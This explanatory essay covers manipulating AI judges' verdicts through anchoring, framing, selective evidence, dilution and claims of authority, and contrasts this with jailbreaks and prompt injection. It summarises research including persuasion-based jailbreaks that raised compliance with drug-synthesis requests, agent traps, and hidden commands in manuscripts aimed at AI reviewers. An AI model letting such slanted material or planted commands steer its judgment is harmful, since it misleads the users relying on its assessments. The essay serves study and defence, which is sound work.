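# Manipulating an AI's judgment without triggering any rule violation

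## What does it mean to manipulate a model's judgment without breaking a rule?

Judgment manipulation means shaping what a language model reads so that its assessment shifts in a way the evidence does not justify, while the request and the answer are both permitted. It concerns models that grade, review, recommend or advise. Most security research on language models has instead studied how to make a model produce something forbidden or obey a stranger's commands.

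Suppose a purchasing manager is choosing a supplier of machine parts and asks a model to assess one supplier's safety record from a file the supplier wrote. The file describes the firm (400 workers, three plants) and lists its safety awards, the hours of training per worker, and the accident figures for two of the plants, both zero. All of this is true, but the supplier left out the figures for the third plant, where 12 workers had serious accidents last year, about twice what is usual for a firm of that size. The model wrongly answers that the record is good and the risk low. Yet the manager asked for nothing improper, no sentence in the file would trip a safety filter, and "low risk" is an acceptable thing for a model to write about a supplier.

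"Wrong" needs some care here. A model can weigh its evidence well and still end up with a false verdict, for instance if the supplier forged a document that nobody could have seen through. It can also reach a true verdict by luck. The definition turns on whether the file moved the assessment further than the file deserved. In this case it did: a careful reader would have noticed that the figures cover two plants out of three, and that the author wants the contract. (How far a piece of evidence should move a judge is a question with a fairly exact answer, which the next section gives.)

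A judge's context is all the text it has when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's words, and any pages or documents the system has retrieved. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) point out in *Reasoning Hijacking* that standard models process all of this as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and struggle to distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted material. Developers have tried to fix this with special markers and extra training. But even perfect separation of instructions from data would not have helped the purchasing manager, because the model was supposed to read and use the supplier's file.

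Models are commonly given tasks that call for an assessment that could properly go either way, so no rule against a particular answer can protect these tasks from manipulation. Models grade essays and the output of other models, review papers and code, sort patients or support tickets by urgency (triage), recommend products, and check factual claims. A model that grades, ranks or checks the work or claims of others is called an AI judge.

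Three parties can shape the context. The user can, often without meaning to, by mentioning that the deal has to close on Friday and that the supplier seems fine. So can whoever wrote a page that the model retrieves, such as a trade journalist who published a flattering profile. The party under judgment can too, as the supplier did, and it needs little access to do so. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark from Amazon, cast their attackers as vendors, buyers, sellers and outside contributors to a software project. Each can write only where someone in that role normally writes. None of them can see the user's exact request or the model's reasoning, but they know which decisions their material is likely to inform, just as a supplier knows that buyers ask about safety.

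Four of the main means work through the content of the material, and the supplier could have used any of them:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number or suggested answer on a later estimate, beyond its value as evidence. The supplier opens the file by giving itself 9 out of 10 for safety, and the model, which would otherwise have given 5, gives 8.
- Framing changes the wording or presentation and leaves the facts as they were. The supplier writes that 97% of its workers had no serious accident last year, where it could have written that 3% had one.
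- Selective evidence consists of true statements, chosen or arranged so that they suggest a conclusion the full record does not support. The supplier gives the figures for the two plants without accidents.
- Dilution is the weakening of good evidence by irrelevant or repetitive material placed beside it. The supplier includes the accident log of the third plant, in full, among sixty pages of training certificates.

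Claims of authority or interest can influence a model's verdict by changing who seems to be making a statement. A line praising the supplier may count for more if it appears to come from an inspector.

### How it differs from a jailbreak and from prompt injection

Developers train models to decline requests they judge harmful, which is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what that training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions. Someone hides instructions in material the model was only meant to read, and the model carries them out. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, whose text enters the conversation because today's products draw on many sources.

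| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Judgment manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Output that the model should refuse to give | An action or answer the user did not ask for | A slanted verdict on the question the user did ask |
| What the input contains | A forbidden request, often in disguise | A command inside a page, email or document | Claims, figures and emphasis, with no command and no forbidden request |
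| Would refusing be right? | Yes | The model should ignore the command and carry on with the user's task | No, because the user has a legitimate need for an assessment |
| How could anyone tell that it worked? | By reading the answer | By comparing what the model did with what the user asked | By comparing the verdict with a known right answer, or with the verdict on the same case without the slanted material |

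The last row causes most of the practical trouble. An answer of "low risk" doesn't show that anything went wrong, whereas a reader who sees a model's instructions for making something dangerous knows at once that a safeguard failed. Liu and colleagues therefore include a comparison in their definition of "reasoning hijacking." An attack counts only if the user's task stays the same, no planted text directly orders a particular answer or a new task, and the final answer differs from the one the model gives on the clean input. Checking the third condition requires a second run of the model.

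A changed answer doesn't by itself show manipulation, though, because honest material changes answers too. If the supplier's file had contained a regulator's audit showing that the third plant's accident figures were a clerical error, a model would have been right to move from "high risk" to "low risk". So comparing the answers also requires judging how much weight the added material deserved.

The distinction from prompt injection is less clear than the table suggests, and attackers are making it less clear still. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible stories. In one example from 2025, the planted email read like a routine follow-up about staffing and presented the theft of an employee's details as an ordinary step in a compliance process.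 It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as attacks or ordinary content usually miss such messages, because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary background. These attacks belong in the middle column because they still end in an action the user never asked for, but their methods are becoming more like those in the right-hand column.

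Zhang and colleagues propose defining an injection by authority instead of wording. They argue that wording cannot define it because useful documents are full of instructions that a model ought to follow, and because a false statement can steer a decision just as well as an order can. Under their definition, planted content is an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In their leading example, a user asks a model to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The buyer's figure is an injection, even if it is merely stated as a fact, because the buyer has no authority to determine the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false reason would have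 been misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

This is a good boundary where it applies. It catches attacks that a search for commands would miss, and a company can write it down before anything goes wrong. But it depends on someone having decided which source is decisive. If the purchasing manager names the regulator's accident register as decisive, a contrary figure from the supplier is an injection, but the same figure is not an injection if the manager asked for a summary of the supplier's claims. People usually just ask for an assessment, in which case no source is decisive and the model has to weigh them all. Zhang and colleagues leave such cases out of their benchmark, without denying that some may be injections. The rule also takes some skill to apply, even when it is spelled out. Two annotators independently checked 111 draft cases and agreed 98.2% of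 the time on whether the outcome was harmful, but only 84.7% of the time on the condition about authority. The team then revised or discarded the problem cases and kept 90.

Manipulating a model's judgment can also involve material that contains no falsehoods. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) study passages that are factually correct but favour one side of an open question. Neither a fact-checker nor a scanner for hidden instructions finds anything wrong with them. Many of the questions in the study, such as whether a country should tighten its limits on carbon emissions, have no single right answer, but one can still ask whether a model changed its answer because it learned something or because most of what it read came from one side.

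### Ordinary persuasion with a forbidden result

A large experiment from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania is a borderline case between manipulating a model's judgment and jailbreaking it. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs or their ingredients. The models' developers want them to refuse such requests, and all three models were set to reason before answering. The team used no technical tricks, only seven principles of influence from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the co-authors: authority, commitment (getting agreement to something small first), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (the suggestion that others do the same) and unity (a shared identity).

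For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It was higher with the persuasive prompts in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

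The direction of the effect is about as well established as a single study can make it, but its size is harder to generalize. The researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% describes requests near the limit of what the models would do, not harmful requests in general. Compliance also varied widely between the control prompts. With the same models and substances, it averaged 19% for the "liking" control and 57% for the "social proof" control. That 38-point gap between supposedly neutral prompts is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, since much depends on how each one was worded.

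An earlier version of the study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1% in GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that does not reason before it answers. The newer models are probably harder to persuade, and their written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them. But the two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study also included a much milder request, to insult the user.

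Meincke told Penn Today that people can "jailbreak or bypass protections with basic persuasion techniques". "Jailbreak" is the right word because the models in the experiment should have refused but gave help that their developers had trained them to withhold, and anyone who reads the answers can see the failure. Judgment manipulation can use the same techniques. For example, a claim of authority can help a supplier obtain a good rating, just as it can help someone obtain a forbidden recipe.

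The experiment cannot show whether persuasion shifts a model's verdicts as much as its compliance, because it measured only compliance. The explanation that Meincke and colleagues find most plausible gives some reason to expect an effect. Models learn from human writing in which people defer to experts and go along with their group, and later training with human feedback rewards polite and cooperative answers. These influences are not limited to forbidden requests. Refusal training, however, gives a model a reason to resist only when a request is harmful, so it gives the model no reason to resist when asked to assess a supplier.

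### The "AI Agent Traps" taxonomy

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers a broader range of these attacks. It describes web content designed to misdirect AI agents, which are models that browse, use tools and act for a user, and sorts these traps into six classes by target. Content injection targets perception by placing commands where software reads them but people do not look, such as a web page's hidden code. Semantic manipulation targets reasoning. Cognitive state traps corrupt memory and learning, and behavioural control traps use explicit commands to take over the agent's actions. Of the remaining two classes, one targets whole populations of agents and the other targets the human overseer.

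Franklin and colleagues distinguish semantic manipulation from injected commands, defining it as corrupting an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands". In their first example, which is close to the supplier's file, an author fills a page with emotive or authoritative-sounding language, and a model that summarises the page adopts the same slant. They treat anchoring and framing as part of the same weakness.

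The class only partly overlaps with judgment manipulation, however. It includes critic evasion, in which an attacker presents a harmful instruction as a teaching exercise or a security test so that a checking model lets it through. By the table above, that is a jailbreak. It also includes persona hyperstition, in which stories about a model's character circulate online, return to the model through search or training, and then shape how it behaves. This has little to do with a verdict on a particular case. Some attacks on judgment also fall into other classes. Planting fabricated documents in an archive that a model consults is classed as a cognitive state trap, although a false document can mislead a judge without containing a single command. Hidden text in a scientific manuscript that orders an AI reviewer to recommend acceptance is classed as content injection. That attack uses a command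 to produce a bad verdict, whereas the Wharton experiment used ordinary rhetoric to produce forbidden output.

*AI Agent Traps* classifies traps and reviews other people's experiments. Its evidence on framing comes mostly from studies of how wording and position shift a model's output, few of which involve an attacker. Franklin and colleagues note that many of their categories had no standard tests. Some tests have appeared since. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) turned four of the six classes into test cases, but covered semantic manipulation only through stories about a model's persona, leaving out slanted evidence and framing. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests AI agents that do security work, distinguishes traps that try to make the agent follow an instruction from traps that fabricate evidence or bias the agent towards a wrong hypothesis. The Amazon benchmark, which includes false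 policies and false statements of fact, came out in November 2026.

Detection may stay difficult even with better tests. Franklin and colleagues write that traps are often "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language", and the supplier's file shows why. A supplier with an excellent record would also list its awards, put its best figures first and write confidently. The two firms could submit nearly the same pages, and a filter that examines only those pages has little evidence for telling them apart unless it checks for information about the third plant.

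## When should a judge change its mind, and by how much?

A judge should move towards a claim when it meets evidence that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. How far it should move depends on how much more probable. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are the judge's odds before it sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

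Suppose the purchasing manager learns that a supplier passed an unannounced inspection. 60% of safe suppliers pass and 20% of unsafe ones do, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the manager started at even odds that the supplier was safe, the new odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%. A colleague who had heard bad things about the firm and started at 1 to 4 should end at 3 to 4, or 43%. The two still disagree, but neither has made a mistake, because both multiplied their odds by 3. Manipulation makes a judge multiply by a factor the evidence doesn't support.

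A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 75% of the suppliers it calls "75% likely to be safe" should be safe. Checking calibration takes many cases, whereas Bayes' rule applies to a single one. A calibrated judge can still be unhelpful. If half of all suppliers are safe, a judge that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe suppliers from unsafe ones. Researchers therefore use scoring formulas that also reward a judge for telling cases apart.

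### Four requirements

Some of what a judge reads has no value as evidence. The economist Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), calls a signal "neutral" if it leaves every possible prior belief unchanged, which happens exactly when the signal is equally probable whatever the truth is (a likelihood ratio of 1). If unsafe suppliers rate themselves 9 out of 10 for safety as often as safe ones do, a supplier's 9 is neutral and should not change the judge's estimate.

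Rewording the evidence should not change the verdict. "97% of workers had no serious accident" and "3% had one" report the same fact, so they have the same likelihood ratio. Milgrom calls such signals equivalent and points out that they lead to the same updated belief from any prior belief.

A judge should multiply the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the supplier passed the inspection (a ratio of 3) and also sends a training certificate that safe and unsafe firms are equally likely to have (a ratio of 1). The product is still 3, and would be even if the supplier sent sixty such certificates. Irrelevant facts should not weaken relevant ones, but a judge that averaged the strength of the items would drift back towards its prior with every certificate. Psychologists have found that people do something similar. A second copy of the inspection report is not independent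 evidence, so the two copies together have a ratio of 3, not 9.

Finally, a judge must consider how someone selected the evidence. The model observes that the supplier *showed* it two accident-free plants, so the right likelihood ratio compares how likely a safe firm is to show this with how likely an unsafe firm is to do so. If unsafe firms can usually find two good plants to write about, the ratio is close to 1, even if the figures are true.

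### Three passes

A small example shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. Half of all products are good. A good product passes each test with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.5. A seller shows a buyer three passes.

If the seller ran only three tests, a good product would pass them all with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a bad one with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is about 5.8, and the chance that the product is good is 85%. A naive reader also answers 85% in every other case.

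Now suppose the seller ran ten tests and shows the best three. The buyer would see three passes whenever the product passed at least three tests, which a good product almost always does and a bad one does 94.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.06 and the chance that the product is good to 51%. Most of the damage comes from the first few extra tests:

| Tests the seller ran, showing the best three | Chance that the product is good |
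|---|---|
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 10 | 51% |

The answer changes again if the seller ran ten tests and always shows every pass. Three passes then mean that the other seven tests failed, which is very unlikely if the product is good. The likelihood ratio is 1.8³ × 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 13,400, and the chance that the product is good is below 0.01%.

The buyer holds the same three certificates in each case. If sellers routinely run ten tests and show the best three, a buyer who says "85%" will be right about half the time, and so is poorly calibrated even though no document is false. Often the buyer doesn't know what the seller did. A buyer who thinks it equally likely that the seller ran only three tests or picked the best three of ten should say 62%.

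### How scepticism can force a seller to disclose everything

Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Milgrom, showed in 1981 that under certain conditions sellers who never lie can't profit from leaving things out. Grossman did so in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose each supplier has an official safety score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally common, and can show or withhold it but cannot forge it. If all of them withheld their scores, a buyer would expect the average of 5.5, so suppliers with a 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. The buyer would then expect a withheld score to be between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so suppliers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only suppliers with a 1 have no reason to show their score, and the buyer can treat any withheld score as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.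 In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The result holds only if communication is free, false reports are impossible, and the buyer knows which way the seller wants to push the decision. The buyer must also be able to tell when something is missing. The supplier's file happens to meet that last condition, because it mentions three plants and gives figures for only two. A sceptical reader would assume the worst about the third. If the supplier had left out the number of plants, the reader would have had no specific gap to suspect.

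Unravelling stops when a seller might honestly have nothing to show. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, credits this finding to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988). In the example above, suppose half the suppliers never received a score and cannot prove it. Suppliers with scores from 1 to 4 keep quiet and blend in with them, so the buyer's best estimate for a silent supplier is 4.6. This concealment makes the buyer underrate the suppliers without a score, whose true average is 5.5. Gao finds the same pattern with large datasets. Senders with little data disclose all of it and suffer from the reader's suspicion, while senders with a lot of data can drop the bad observations and appear better than they are.

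*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2022) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when the private trading began, so the manager can cut a weak early period from the record, and investors can't rule this out, however long the record is.

Limited space has a similar effect, even when the reader knows exactly how much evidence the sender holds. If a sender may show only three results out of fifty, the reader cannot treat the omission of the other forty-seven as proof that the sender is hiding unfavorable results.

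### People are not sceptical enough

Experiments show that people make some of these inferences, but not enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had senders with private information decide whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In another laboratory study, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, some senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Those senders expected that revealing only one would make receivers more suspicious about the other, but it did not. The purchasing manager's supplier made the same kind of partial disclosure, and on this evidence many human readers would have missed it too.

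*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the three-passes example. In its experiment, 414 students played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball carried a letter from A to D. A was on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow one, so a randomly drawn A favours red by a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The sender saw the urn's colour, drew some balls and chose which to show the receiver. The more confident the receiver was that the urn was red, the more the sender earned. Some senders could show one ball out of 1, 10 or 50 drawn, and others three out of 3, 10 or 50. Receivers knew these numbers.

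When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, almost exactly what a ratio of 4.5 implies. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers put it at 64%. A sender with 50 balls nearly always has an A to show, whatever the colour of the urn, so the answer should have been about 50% if the sender was purely selfish.

That comparison is a little unfair to the receivers, because some senders were not purely selfish. A minority avoided showing good letters from a yellow urn, apparently because they disliked misleading people, so an A still had some value as evidence. Farina and colleagues therefore calculated the best guesses given how senders actually behaved. With one ball to show, going from 1 ball to 50 should have lowered guesses by about 26 points for equally good-looking messages, but lowered them by 17. With three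 balls to show, going from 3 to 50 should have lowered them by 43 points, but lowered them by 28. In both cases, people made about two thirds of the correction. Their guesses were too high on average in all six versions of the game, by 5 to 12 points.

Receivers made errors of similar size whether the sender hid evidence or picked favorable evidence, but picking did more harm overall because it was much more common. Senders with no spare balls left about a third of their slots empty, while senders with 10 or 50 balls filled nearly all of them. Requiring senders to fill every slot would therefore have achieved little, since a file can look complete and still be badly slanted.

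But a careful reader can sometimes learn more from selected evidence than from a random sample. In theory, the correlation between the truth and the reader's guess is 0.69 when the sender draws three balls and shows all three, and 0.84 when the sender draws ten and shows the best three. A sender with a yellow urn often can't find three good letters among ten balls, so a mediocre selection reveals the urn. With 50 balls, the predicted correlation drops to 0.22 because almost any sender can find three good letters. A judge that discounted all selected evidence by a fixed amount would get both cases wrong.

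Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct too little because they find the correction hard or because they never think of it. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers on their side of 100, adding others only if that side had fewer than three. For example, a participant might see 130, guess "above", and then be shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must both be below 100. Such numbers average 70, so the best estimate is 110.

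All participants had correctly answered questions about the rule before starting, but many simply averaged the numbers on the screen. For 60% of participants, the typical answer was either exactly right or exactly what one gets by ignoring the missing numbers. A short reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut this neglect by about half. More complicated numbers increased it, even when the missing ones were no harder to work out. Enke concludes that many people never think of the unseen evidence, which seems right given how well the reminder worked.

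Hearing from both sides does not necessarily correct the judgment of a reader who takes evidence at face value. In an example from *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the opponent shows only 4s. A reader who sees equally many of each and takes them at face value estimates the average as 6.5. Every observation is true, but giving both sides equal space made the rare 9s look as common as the 4s. Cao and Sun show that, with enough observations, the error disappears if each observation is assigned its own slot in advance and the slot stays empty when the advocate withholds the observation. The advocate for the high number then fills a fifth of the slots and the opponent fills four fifths, so the visible average is 5.

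### Evaluators that could look at thousands of facts

Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, reach a more reassuring result about selective disclosure. They compare a black-box algorithm, which assesses everyone on the same fixed list of inputs, with a human evaluator, who sees fewer facts but can learn different ones about each person. To favour the human evaluator, they assume that the evaluator sees whichever facts serve the person best. They find that the person's average gain over facing an evaluator who sees none of these optional facts shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. This holds whether the evaluator takes the chosen facts at face value or reasons about why the person chose them.

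This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the outcome stays equally hard to predict as the number of facts grows, so any small set of them reveals less and less. The second is that the person doesn't know beforehand which of the optional facts matter, or in which direction. Iakovlev and Liang show that the result can fail if the person knows what certain facts predict, or if only a few facts matter and the person can disclose them all.

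This doesn't help the purchasing manager much, because every supplier knows what an accident figure means to a buyer. The term "black box" can also mislead here, because a language model may be opaque and still correspond to the *human* evaluator in this comparison. It does so when it reads a file that the supplier wrote, since the supplier chooses the inputs. A model that scored every supplier on the same required figures would be closer to the black box.

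### Context can be evidence

A judge that tried to meet the four requirements by ignoring tone, source and emphasis altogether would make different mistakes. Iakovlev and Liang mention a patient with dizziness and an electrolyte imbalance, which a doctor may interpret differently after learning that the patient is fasting. A note about fasting could look like an aside in a medical file, and a judge that had learned to skip asides would miss it.

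How much a judge should change its mind also depends on who is making the statement. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2023) studies sources that report the truth when they know it and the answer they favour when they don't. Suppose a trade association of this kind favours "safe" and knows the truth half the time. If it calls a supplier unsafe, the supplier is unsafe, because an uninformed association would have said "safe". If it calls the supplier safe, the likelihood ratio is only 2, which raises a judge's probability that the supplier is safe from 50% to 67%. A judge that ignored the source would treat the two reports as equally strong.

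Wording and length can carry information in the same way. If a supplier writes "no serious accidents at our two northern plants" when "no serious accidents" would have been shorter and more flattering, a careful reader has reason to ask about its other plants. In Jiang's hedge fund model, managers sometimes include early losses they could have left out, and investors are right to give a longer record some credit because a fund with a short history could not have produced one.

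So the requirements about numbers and wording apply only when the number or wording is uninformative. This makes experiments harder to interpret. A researcher who puts a random number into a prompt knows that its likelihood ratio is 1, but the model usually lacks that information. Outside the laboratory, a number next to a question often comes from someone who had a reason to write it, so some movement towards it may be sensible. There is much stronger reason to call the movement an error when the model is told that the number is random, or when its answer moves further than even a well-informed source would justify.

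## How far does a number or a suggested answer move the verdict?

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 said 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 said 45%, according to Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. The number on the wheel gave no evidence about the answer (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the estimates should have been the same.

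Psychologists measure the pull with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. A judge that ignores the anchor scores 0, and one whose estimate moves as far as the anchor does scores 1. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. In the online experiment in *Fooling with facts* (2019), anchors labeled as predictions had an especially strong effect on people.

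### Numbers placed before a question

Early tests on language models copied the human procedure. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, asked a model for an estimate both directly and after asking it to compare the quantity with a given number. They counted any difference between the two answers as anchoring.

Huang and colleagues built a larger set of 100 questions that common models would be unlikely to know the answers to. For 60 of them, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number (are there more or fewer than 2,500 fjords in Norway?) and then asked for the answer. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant number before the question, such as the number a slot machine had stopped on. They generally sampled 100 answers per condition. A question in the first group counted as anchored if the difference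 was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. In the second group, the average change in the answer had to exceed 20%.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
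| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

The last two columns use different thresholds, so the gap between them is only suggestive. The stronger models rarely reacted to a slot machine's number but reacted to the comparison number on about a third of the questions, perhaps partly because a comparison number looks more informative. The figures may be somewhat too high, because both measures ignore direction and count a move away from the anchor as anchoring.

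*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) addresses the first problem with an experiment that changed only where the number came from. Jhang took 50 factual questions and multiplied and divided each true answer by 1.5 to get two anchors. If the truth was 300, the model saw 450 or 200. The same number came from an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and a "reliable reference source" in the other. Jhang calculated the index on a logarithmic scale, where 450 and 200 are equally far from 300.

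With the random number, Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning switched off, had an index of about 0.95. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates after the high number were about 2.15 times its estimates after the low one. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, which means its estimates differed by about 3%. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, likewise separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and tests several ways an anchor can enter the prompt.

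Jhang's low scores don't prove that the models resist anchoring. In preliminary tests, gpt-6.1-sol and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, and a model that can do so doesn't need an anchor. In Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the index for gpt-oss-120b was exactly 0 for known facts and close to 1 for quantities involving invented commodities. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational in the second case, since it was the only information the model had.

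Confidence seems to protect a model from anchoring, whether or not that confidence is justified. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and were swayed when they were accurate but unsure. This is a problem for the purchasing manager, because a model has no firm prior estimate of a little-known supplier of machine parts and so has little resistance to the supplier's 9 out of 10 for safety.

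In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told seller agents to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations and found that it influenced the other models much as it influences people. But in the pricing test of *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, the anchoring index was only 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5, and the other models tested gave identical answers whatever the anchor.

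### An earlier score in front of an AI judge

AI judges often receive a previous verdict, such as when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and has it graded again. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how this affects eight models, using 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the anchored condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

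Average scores fell in all eight models, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points, while Llama-3.3-70B's scores fell by only 0.03 points. All the planted scores were failing, so the experiment didn't measure how far a flattering score would raise a verdict, which is the effect a supplier would want.

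This may not be a mistake, since the judges couldn't have known that the scores were random, and a failing grade for an earlier draft is some evidence about the next one. But the size of the earlier score should matter, and in one case it hardly did. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 without the extra information, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw an attempt number and a score. The 4.36 average barely changed whether the earlier score was a terrible 1.0 or a near-miss 3.9, which looks more like a general markdown for having failed before than a pull towards a number. On a summary, by contrast, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, an anchoring index of 0.27.

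The same team then tested labels instead of scores, using messages from a commercial compliance system for which people had supplied the correct answers. Showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label, presented as an earlier verdict, lowered its accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without the label, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the wrong one. On a second set of 222 messages that the company's old classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it worked alone but only 11.3% when it saw the old verdict. Because every label in these tests was wrong, the results show how much a bad verdict can lower accuracy, but not whether a judge would do better to ignore earlier verdicts altogether.

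### Suggested answers

A suggested answer works like an anchor for questions whose answer isn't a number. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* on three small reasoning models: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. They took four-option exam questions and added a sentence in which a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog favoured one option, right or wrong. Each model answered 800 questions, 200 or 500 times each per condition, so the researchers could see how the whole distribution of answers moved.

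The results are easiest to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For an answer the model gives with probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Guo and colleagues found that, to a good approximation:

log-odds with the hint = log-odds without the hint + α + η

Here α depends only on the source, and η depends on how susceptible the model is for that question and option. Across questions, η averages roughly zero. The probabilities of the other three options fall but stay in the same proportions to one another. This formula accounted for 93% to 98% of the change in the answers, depending on the model, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

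Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant, as a likelihood ratio does in Bayes' rule. A shift of 1.5 multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If a model calls the supplier "low risk" in 20% of its answers, a hint of that strength raises the odds of that answer from 0.25 to 1.12, and its share to 53%. An answer with a 5% share would rise to 19%, though this figure is an extrapolation, because the average shift was roughly constant only for answers that started between 10% and 90%. The same hint can therefore reverse a close verdict but leave a firm one unchanged, so a flip rate depends heavily on which cases a researcher picks.

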